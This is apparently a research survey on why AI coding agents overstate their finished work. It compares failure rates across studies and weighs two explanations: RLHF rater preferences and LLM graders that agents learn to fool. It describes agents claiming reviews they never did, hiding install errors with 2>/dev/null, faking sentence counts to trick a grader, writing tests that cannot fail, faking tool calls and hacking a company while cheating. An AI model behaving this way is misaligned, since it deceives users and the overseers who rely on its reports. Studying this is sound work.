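*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also reports low rates. Coding agents in its experiments could mark their work as verified. They did so without running a relevant check after their last code change in 22 of 510 runs with one set-up and 32 of 510 with another. These counts need some caution because an AI assistant reviewed the records and had access to the overall results.

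| Source | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| *Knowing When to Stop* | "Verified" mark with no relevant check after the last edit | All runs, in two set-ups | 4.3% and 6.3% |
| Zhang | Any overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% |
| *AgentSWE* | Report that the agent's own record contradicts | Final reports | 14.8% |
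| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Inaccurate self-reporting | Episodes of developer pushback | 22.58% |
| Zhang | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Work reports | 37.24% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of full coverage, or silence about the gap | Reviews that missed a file | 80.4% |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from the denominator. Smyth's 80.4% leaves out runs in which the agent touched every file and so had no gap to hide. Of all 1,140 runs, 55% had misleading summaries, or 36% if summaries that just don't mention the gap aren't counted. The same runs therefore give very different rates depending on the definition. The 36% is close to the rates from SWE-chat, but this is a coincidence, since the tasks are so different.

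The threshold for counting a failure matters just as much. Zhang's 34.7% and 1.8% describe the same sessions and differ only in how severe a case must be to count. AgentSWE requires a contradiction in the agent's own record, while Zhang also counts confident claims that the agent never checked.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the kind of work. Agents had little to overstate in a short session that ended with a passing test, and much more in a review of a large set of files. The best estimate is that roughly a third of ordinary sessions with early-2026 models contain at least one claim that goes beyond the record, and that most of these claims are mild. For long reviews, the estimate is closer to half.

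None of these studies reports how often agents write "production-ready", "fully tested" or "comprehensive", or how often the work deserves those words. Zhang's judge ignores enthusiasm that comes without a false claim, Yang's team assesses only statements that someone could check, and Smyth's judge looks only at claims about which files the agent read. An agent that calls an ordinary bug fix "production-ready" and says nothing else wrong could pass all of these tests. These words, which developers joke about, could be much more common than false claims, or they could have faded while the false claims continued. Counting them would be easy because the SWE-chat logs are public, but deciding when "production-ready" is false would be much harder.

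### What it costs the user

Yang and colleagues measured the user turns and agent time that followed when users challenged a false claim. They counted each reporting problem as one case, even if it involved several claims. On average, a case took 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raise these averages, and the medians are three turns and 5.57 minutes. In the longest tenth of cases, the recorded time was more than half an hour.

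The recorded time covers the agent writing and running commands. It leaves out the time the user spent reading, thinking and typing, so it doesn't measure lost labour. Some logs also lack timings.

It is also unclear how much of this effort the false report caused. When a user questioned the to-do list that had supposedly grown to 14 items, the agent recounted the files and corrected the project's records. Only the number had been wrong, so an accurate report would have saved all of that work. When the agent had pushed its changes to the wrong repository, it had to find the mistake, connect to the right one and push again. An accurate report would have spared the user from discovering the problem, but someone would still have had to redo the push. The averages include both kinds of effort, so they overstate the extra effort caused by the wording alone. They also leave out false claims that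 nobody caught, which may have done the most damage.

Users were unhappier in these exchanges. A language model labelled the emotion in 849 of their messages, and the researchers reviewed its labels. Dissatisfaction appeared in 40.28% of these messages, compared with 17.90% of the same number of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. Part of the gap exists because each case begins with a user objecting to something, but dissatisfaction was still at 30.71% without those first objections. The users may have been more annoyed by the broken software than by the false report, and the comparison can't separate the two.

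Lasting damage seems rare. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the only harm to the developer in 90.50% of all episodes, including those unrelated to self-reporting, was extra effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. But developers had to catch most problems themselves. Where the log shows how an episode ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% of cases, while 91% required explicit pushback. Relying on pushback works less well when a developer hands over a job and comes back hours later.

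OverclaimBench shows more directly what a user might miss by believing the summary. Each task contained one to four planted defects, and the team had confirmed in advance that a model could find each one when given only the relevant files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have reported, compared with 42.0% for agents that did not disclose a gap in their review and 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

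Agents missed defects because they had not read the evidence, not because they made false claims about their reviews. They reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence had passed through their working memory, and only 1.8% when it had not. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs came from the proof-vetting task, where the defects were especially hard to spot. False claims affect what the user does next. A user who learns that a review of a payments service was partial can have the other files checked before release, but one who reads that the agent went through every file has no obvious reason to look again.

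## The case that human approval taught the habit

People who rate a coding agent's output have much the same trouble checking its claims as the user who reads that the agent went through every file. Suppose a rater compares two attempts at a database migration. Both agents built the new tables, but neither moved the old data across. One ends with "Migration complete" and a column of ticks. The other explains that the tables are ready but the data still has to be moved. The rater can see the tone and the ticks within seconds, but to discover that the first agent never moved the data, they would have to read the code and notice that a step is missing. The only visible sign of trouble is the second agent's honest explanation, which makes its attempt look worse.

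If enough raters choose the confident message, training on their choices teaches the model to write that way. This can happen without a scheming model or lazy raters, because missing work is harder to see than a tidy summary. The judge that Smyth and colleagues used could spot false claims of full coverage because it had a list of the files each agent had missed, which a rater who sees only the reply does not have.

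### From choices to a reward

Preference training, or RLHF, uses a reward model, which predicts raters' choices and gives each output a numerical score.

The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write it in roughly this form:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

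Here r(A) is the reward for output A. If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. Solving the formula for the difference in rewards gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who choose A. The difference is 0.85 if 70% of raters choose A, and 2.20 if 90% do. In practice, developers fit all the pairs at once by adjusting the reward model until the choices people made are as likely as possible.

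The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons, so a choice someone made after running the program counts as much as one made at a glance.

In a toy example with invented numbers, raters compare two summaries of the same half-done work, one confident and one plain. When they don't check the code, 70% pick the confident summary, but when they do check, only 10% pick it. If raters check the code in a share c of cases, the confident summary wins 0.7(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.7 − 0.6c of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever c is below one third.

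| Cases in which raters check the code | Comparisons the confident summary wins | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | +0.85 |
| 20% | 58% | +0.32 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 40% | −0.41 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

The threshold depends on how well raters check. If 30% of them still chose the confident summary after a hurried check, raters would have to check more than half of the cases for the plain one to be preferred.

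Training can also turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Under the standard version of this penalty, the ideal result multiplies the odds of each output by e^(r/k), where r is the output's reward and k is the weight of the penalty. In the 20% row, the confident summary's reward is 0.32 higher. If k is 0.1, a model that began by writing the confident version half the time would end up doing so about 96% of the time, even though raters rejected that version in 42% of their comparisons.

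### When the rater sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed mathematically how preference training behaves when raters can't see everything. In their model, the agent's work has a true value to the human, but the rater sees only some observations, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. Developers then apply ordinary preference training, which assumes that the rater saw everything, so the agent that scores best is the one whose work looks best to the rater.

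Lang's team defines two ways in which this can go wrong. Both compare the trained agent with a reference agent, here one that does the best possible job by the true measure:

- Deceptive inflation: on average the rater overestimates the agent's work by more than they would overestimate the reference agent's, and the agent looks better to the rater than the reference agent does.
- Overjustification: on average the rater underestimates the agent's work by less than they would underestimate the reference agent's, but the agent does a worse job by the true measure.

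They prove that if training selects an agent that isn't truly the best over one that is, the selected agent must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees. The definition of "deceptive" refers only to what the rater comes to believe and how the agent scores, so it doesn't require intent.

In their main example, a coding agent at a user's terminal has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log. The agent can add 2>/dev/null to a command to discard its error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only that the driver installed correctly, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

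What the agent learns depends on how the rater reads that log. The rater deducts 5 points for a failed installation and a further r points for hiding it. If the rater thinks the quiet log conceals a failure with probability p, the log's expected penalty is p(5 + r). An honest log that shows the error loses 5 points, so hiding scores better whenever p is below 5 / (5 + r). If the rater considers hiding a failure as bad as the failure itself, r is also 5, and the agent will learn to hide errors unless the rater thinks a quiet log is more likely than not to conceal one. The team trained simulated agents across a range of values, and the agents switched from hiding to honest logging exactly where the formula predicted.

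Overjustification looks more like the long pull request descriptions that Willison folds away. In the example of overjustification, the agent installs a package that prints nothing when it succeeds. A sceptical rater may conclude from the silence that the agent never tried, so the agent learns to switch on a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Lang's team compares this to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

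Lang's team leaves the agent's final summary out of their analysis by assuming that what the rater sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent chooses to tell them. They mention the harder case of an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the balance is growing, but they don't analyze it. The theorem still holds if the agent's message is counted as part of the world that the rater observes. However, the size of the incentive depends on how much raters trust the message, which can't be derived mathematically.

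Inflated summaries also get less approval from people who have learned to discount them. In the same model, the gap between looking good and being good disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Lang's team says no real rater does this, but developers who joke about "production-ready" have moved some way towards it.

### Whether raters do fall for confidence

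The direct evidence about people is fairly old for this field. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors and judged how assertive each text was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive.

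Assertiveness and perceived quality were also correlated, at 0.68. This finding is weaker because good answers may simply sound more assured, and Hosking's team says it can't tell which influences the other. A product description is also supposed to sound confident. The team's evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is weaker still. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality, but the two models differ in many other ways.

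More recent studies mostly examine reward models, which cost less to test than people. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on maths and general-knowledge questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. When both versions were wrong, every reward model scored the unhedged version higher significantly more often, although the hedged one would do less harm. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A summary that says "I haven't tested the upload page" is a slightly different kind of admission, since it states a fact about the work, but a reward model that marks down hedges may well mark it down too.

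Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of each answer roughly the same. Reward models and LLM judges preferred the list version 89.5% of the time. Of the five features, vagueness is the most relevant to claims like "production-ready" and "comprehensive". The team guesses that raters punish vague claims less because they are harder to prove false. Reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness.

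That last result complicates the case. In the data used to train these reward models, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the jargon-heavy one 54.4% of the time. But when the team asked people to judge the controlled rewrites, the five features correlated slightly negatively with their choices (−0.12 on average), compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. People did share the preference for lists, and the reward models came closest to human judgment on that feature. For the other features, the reward models seem to have learned a weak pattern in human choices and exaggerated it. If something similar happened with coding agents, raters may never have liked inflated self-assessments very much.

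The evidence that human approval taught agents to use ticks and emojis is weak. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, warns that voters may favour longer, more confident answers with more emojis, and that some may not read both answers carefully, but it gives no measurements to support this. *BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for correcting reward models, treats emojis and exclamation marks as one superficial bias to test for and hedging as another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that in MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons, length (0.34) and structured formatting (0.23) influenced people's choices most, followed by more examples (0.22) and bold or italic text (0.17). Emojis scored 0.00, though this may only mean that few of the answers used them. Raters' preferences could therefore explain the headed lists in an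 agent's summary more easily than the green ticks.

Developers can also train a preference out of a reward model, and sometimes they overcorrect. Several of the newest reward models that Fein's team tested penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length. A preference for confidence should be just as easy to correct, but the hedging results suggest that nobody had corrected it in those five models.

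All of these studies used general questions or writing tasks. The *BiasReducer* test set, built from chatbot votes, excludes code. The studies provide decent evidence that raters trust assertive text too much and that reward models give lower scores to text that expresses doubt, but applying those findings to summaries of coding work is an inference.

### Programs that survive a quick look

The experiment closest to coding is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained small models, now long out of date, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the code, and they earned more for correct judgments.

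Training raised the share of programs the students approved by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) but still misjudged them more often. Wen's team also ran a reading task, giving people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The team trained that model twice, once on evaluations of similar arguments and once on general votes from a chatbot comparison site.

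| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, reward from evaluations of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The programming result that supporters of the approval explanation often cite came from a model trained without human ratings. The researchers had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model. They saw that their student evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation among the students' own verdicts. The model learned to write programs that passed the easy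 tests and failed the hard ones. Its incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so the students found them harder to read and relied on running a few tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its evaluator wrote. The model's attempt before this training had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

The experiment is about code that looks finished, since the model wrote no summary and nobody graded its prose. It still supports the principle that training against a shallow check produces work that passes that check, and it shows that raters may be misled even with ten minutes to examine the code. But there were only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

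The reading task is closer to prose, because the model argued for its answer and learned to argue more persuasively when it was wrong, but its results have held up worst. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model never saw the stories. When they reran the original set-up, the model ignored the text and answered "A" almost every time, or "B" almost every time. With a newer model, full stories and a few other fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading behaviour didn't appear. Without the full stories but with the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model didn't get worse as its reward rose.

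Wen's team replied that a reward model with limited information is a realistic stand-in for a person without time to read the source. That fairly describes someone rating a coding agent from its final message. But the paper didn't mention the restriction, and a model that can't see the story can't work out the right answer, so it could only learn to persuade. A coding agent can nearly always do the work, so persuasion isn't the only thing it can learn.

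Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations, but they found that the training cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and capped answers at 384 tokens (pieces of text). The cap may have pushed the model towards dense code, which would account for some of the unreadable programs. They accept the broader claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

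### Tests do not read prose

The main objection to the approval explanation is that developers now train coding models largely against tests. A test suite gives the same result whether the agent ends its summary with "Perfect!" or with a list of known bugs. If months of training reward nothing but working code, raters' preference for confident prose should have little effect.

The usual reply is that tests don't score a summary's prose, so its tone could come from any training stage that does. The first part is right. A test-based reward neither favours nor penalises an inflated summary, so training on tests can't have taught agents to inflate their summaries and can't cure them of it. Training on tests should, however, improve the accuracy of the notes that Cursor's agent writes to itself partway through a task, because later work relies on them and a false note can make the agent fail the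 tests. It doesn't correct the final message to the user in this way, because no later work relies on that message.

The claim that some other stage rewards inflated prose has less support. Cursor scores communication, but that needn't favour exaggeration. Companies may also learn from their users' ratings, and Lang's team notes that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed this for ChatGPT in 2024. Users rate an answer without having seen much of the work behind it, so they most resemble the rater in the toy example. A weak signal from either source could be enough to teach the habit, since the tests don't penalize inflated prose and the division step in GRPO can make a small difference in style count as much as a large one in the code.

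*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* offers an explanation along these lines for why self-reporting makes up a growing share of the complaints in its logs while faulty code makes up a shrinking one. It suggests that current rewards may favour correct code and "completion-oriented responses", while honest reporting is harder to measure. The growing share doesn't show that agents' reports got worse. Faulty code and inaccurate reports also appeared in the same sessions about 1.2 times as often as chance would predict, so the two problems aren't entirely separate. The explanation about rewards is a reasonable guess, but the logs can't test it because they contain no information about how the models were trained.

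Tests can also miss the errors that raters miss. Wen's programming model trained only on tests, and it learned to fool people because there were only two tests and both were easy. When the team rewarded real correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Thorough tests therefore weaken the approval explanation for the code itself. How well that explanation fits the summary depends on what raters look at when they compare two coding sessions, which is still an open question. If they run the program and try the feature, most inflated summaries should lose, but if they compare closing messages, the toy example is a fair description of what happens.

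## The case that graders reading the final message taught the habit

An LLM judge, like a human rater, may go by what the agent wrote about its work instead of examining the work. Greenblatt, in his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, thinks that agents oversell their work mainly because of poor grading in reinforcement learning, on tasks where the result is hard to check. Claude Opus 4.5 gave him long lists and ticks on unfinished jobs, and these often felt to him "optimized to bullshit grader AIs or humans" into thinking the work was complete. On this view, the model produces them because outputs with lists and ticks scored well in training.

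He bases this partly on which parts of a job the model skipped. These tended to be the trickier parts, where a mistake was likely and a program couldn't easily check the result. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded agents for leaving out the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission.

In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its output, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which was accurate but hid that the conversion hadn't happened. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent replied that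 it hadn't.

He usually got the same quick admission on other tasks when he asked whether the agent had followed all its instructions. The agent could evidently tell from its own transcript that the job was unfinished, so ignorance doesn't explain the summary.

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, and it affects many kinds of work besides writing summaries. He thinks the habits behind it are mostly "subconscious", and he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clearly intentional way. One such habit may be avoiding tests that could fail. Greenblatt finds agents reluctant to test a program from end to end. He guesses that they learned to associate failing tests with low scores, so they write narrow tests that are sure to pass. Meiklejohn's app fits that description, since none of its 154 tests submitted a post.

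Greenblatt infers this theory about training from behaviour, mostly that of two models on unusually hard work. He is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the grading. But he has seen something like the proposed mechanism outside training. He often has a second agent review the first one's output, and the first agent's write-up sometimes persuades the reviewer that failed work had succeeded. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

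### What OpenAI reports about o3

OpenAI, which knows how it trained its models, has given a similar explanation for their false claims. Its 2025 reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's tests and risks, attributes these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI wrote more generally that, to earn a high reward, reasoning models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task".

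To test for this, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. On conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI measured deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. The improvement came after OpenAI started rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks, which suggests that rewards can change the behaviour, but not that they caused it. The problem remained in long reviews, where the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of the runs that missed a file.

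In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a more direct experiment on o3. They fine-tuned two versions of each of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

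| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that graders reward completion | Broke the promise after reading that graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning had made the model far more responsive to what it had read about the grader. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often without the invented documents as it did after reading that graders reward completion, so by default it behaved as if completion were what counted. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break the promise much less often. The team suspects that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

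Some of this behaviour looks more deliberate than the habits Greenblatt describes. On tests designed to bring it out, the two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. But these checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, and breaking a promise to finish a task differs from describing half-finished work as complete. The experiment supports the claim that this kind of training teaches models to follow the grader, but it doesn't show what the graders of coding agents reward.

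### When a false claim pays

The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that an agent has failed a task, and that the grader gives 1 for success. If the agent admits the failure, it gets some score *a*, which may be 0 or may include credit for partial work. If it claims success, the grader sees through the claim with probability *d* and gives 0, and otherwise gives 1. The claim then earns 1 − *d* on average, so it pays whenever

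1 − *d* > *a*.

Attempts that end in an undetected false claim get higher scores, and training makes whatever those attempts have in common more likely. The agent can therefore pick up the habit without working out that false claims raise its score.

A developer can also punish a false claim by giving it a negative score, −*p*. The claim then pays only when *d* is below (1 − *a*) / (1 + *p*). This is the share of false claims that a grader has to catch before they stop paying:

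| Score for admitting failure | If a caught claim scores 0 | If a caught claim scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |

The first row is the worrying one. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent that honestly reports failure earns nothing, and so does an agent whose false claim of success is caught. Even a very good grader therefore leaves some reward for lying, and a perfect grader would only make the rewards for lying and honesty equal.

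The pressure also depends on how often the agent fails. If it succeeds on a share *s* of its tasks, always claiming success beats honest reporting by (1 − *s*)(1 − *d* − *a*) per task. If the judge catches three quarters of false claims (*d* = 0.75) and gives nothing for admissions (*a* = 0), an agent that succeeds 95% of the time gains 0.0125 per task by always claiming success, while one that succeeds half the time gains 0.125. This fits Greenblatt's impression that the problem is concentrated in difficult work. A developer could therefore see very little of it on easy training tasks and then make it much worse by adding harder ones.

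The value of *d* has to be measured, but a judge that reads only the closing message will catch less than one that reads the transcript.

### Whether LLM judges believe the agent

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It uses 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program checks the database at the end to decide whether the agent succeeded, so the agent's wording has no effect on the result.

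The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these cases the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by telling a customer that a refund was on its way when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this false success. In another 753 cases the agent admitted that it couldn't do what the customer wanted, and the remaining 361 were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for set phrases, and the results matched a manual check of 200 messages 91.5% of the time.

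He then gave about 300 transcripts to five judge models and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. He scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Whole transcript | Closing message hidden | Whole transcript plus the official task requirements |
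|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | no figure |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | no figure |

Advani also tried a checklist, a turn-by-turn review and a version with all the agent's prose removed. No combination got above 0.65. Even the official requirements, which the agents never saw, barely helped.

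Wording had a large effect on the scores of the three judges that Advani examined on this point. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how "completed" the task looked, they scored transcripts with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure. Advani reports that this held whatever the outcome. The gap alone doesn't prove that the judges were gullible, since an agent that writes "I'm unable to process this refund" has nearly always failed, and a judge is right to believe it.

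His rewriting test is cleaner because it changed only the closing message. He took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite that message to report success confidently. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict on 11 of the 45 cases (24%) that had originally contained an explicit admission.

These judges caught about three quarters of the false claims. Under the formula, a false claim would then score higher on average than admitting failure wherever the admission scores less than about 0.24. This is a rough figure from a small customer service test, but many training tasks give no credit for an honest failure, and the judges in this test could read the whole conversation, not just the final message.

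The transcripts contained evidence that the judges missed. Advani trained a simple classifier on word and phrase counts, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The 10% of transcripts it ranked most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's top 10%. The comparison favors the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark. Its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Its classification also changed on 10 of the 50 rewritten messages.

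In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can check independently whether the fix worked, false success made up only 3% of failures, against 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. Advani treats the link between this check and the low rate as a hypothesis, since only one setting had such a check and it produced 15 cases.

The newest of Advani's five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and current models are much better at finding false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a work report and the transcript behind it, with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. It scored about 80 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, and 93 when it also had their taxonomy of common false claims. However, developers don't always use their best model as a grader, because a training run needs an enormous number of verdicts.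 The agents that people complained about in early 2026 must have trained against graders from 2025 or earlier, so Advani's judges date from about the right period to help explain those agents' behaviour.

Even a better judge that can read the transcript needs it to be genuine. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues report that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and that some of the agents had expected the scorer to read them.

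### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Advani's judges only evaluated finished transcripts. Training a model against such a judge is more relevant because it shows what the model learns to write. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPD Before RL* with small models answering science questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, checked each answer against a list of criteria and returned only true or false for each criterion.

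The models first learned from answers by a larger model, which the team had instructed to maximise the score. They then went through reinforcement learning against the judge. After 600 steps, the models mentioned the criteria or praised the correctness, structure or length of their work in 75.2% of answers. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states, one model wrote that its answer covered "the full required derivation", was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. It got full marks for claiming to have a derivation. A competing model that wrote out the formulas got 0.648.

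The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance. The average score across all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the original score had come from the model's claims about its own work.

The grader explanation may be incomplete, though, because the competing model trained against the same judge and made such claims in only 1.7% of its answers. Its score hardly changed after regrading (0.894 to 0.889). The two models differed in their earlier training. The competing model had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on the competing model's own answers, and had never copied the larger model's complete answers. Wang's team suspects that the larger model's answers already included some claims of compliance, which the first model picked up and the judge then rewarded. If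 so, an easily fooled judge amplifies a habit that a model already has, and may have little effect on a model without it. Coding agents could pick up the habit from human status reports or earlier agents' summaries.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes the same effect in a model that predicts what a command or website would return to an agent. An LLM judge scored its predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. During training, the model began inserting assurances into the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without the predictions becoming any more accurate.

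The developers made a tenth of the reward depend on fixed rules that praise can't influence, told the judge to compare predictable content with the real output word for word, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge. The case is useful because real computers don't print praise for a simulator's work, so imitation explains the behavior less easily. Real programs do print success messages, however, which the simulator could have exaggerated.

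SALMON, an earlier method that trained an assistant using a model's judgments of its answers, had a similar problem. According to Yang and colleagues, the assistant began adding comments that called its own answers helpful or perfect. The developers responded with a rule against the assistant judging its own performance.

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI produced the effect on purpose by training a version of GPT-5 against a weaker model's verdicts. Accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger one. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning noted that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote the supposed count after each sentence, marking the 11-word first sentence "(12)". OpenAI describes the added counts as an attempt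 to trick the grader.

Much like "16 tests converted" in a summary, that label takes almost no effort to write and more effort to check than to believe.

Stronger judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model could beat the original model when a strong judge marked both against a list of criteria, and still lose when the same class of judge compared their answers as a whole. A list of criteria leaves things out, so a model can satisfy every item while becoming less precise or more long-winded. If honest reporting isn't on the list, the list does nothing to keep it from getting worse.

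### Two objections from the judges' behaviour

In Advani's test, hiding the agents' closing messages raised the best judge's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, raised three of the others' by 0.004 to 0.076, and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Some of these differences may be noise, since there were only about 100 transcripts of each kind. The judges were poor at telling real success from false success with or without the messages. If the messages were what fooled them, hiding them should have helped much more.

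Advani found the same weakness on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, where coding agents record success or failure in a database and write no closing message. In the 1,879 failures where the agent recorded a verdict, it claimed success 75.8% of the time. The best judge scored only 0.537. It seemed to treat long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had finished.

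This objection shows that things other than prose also mislead judges, but it does less to weaken the claim about training. That claim depends on whether the same work gets a higher score with a more confident ending, not on how accurate a judge is overall. A judge that can't tell from the actions whether the task succeeded has little evidence to weigh against a confident message, and the rewriting test shows that the message alone can change the verdict. Hiding the message from the judge would remove the reward for a confident ending even if the judge's accuracy stayed poor.

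The second objection comes from a 2024 test that Yang and colleagues cite. It used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares two replies to the same request. The researchers answered every request with the same persuasive reply, which said nothing about the task. Against real answers from a version of GPT-4, it won less than 1% of the time. Replies that exploited the structure of the judge's instructions did much better.

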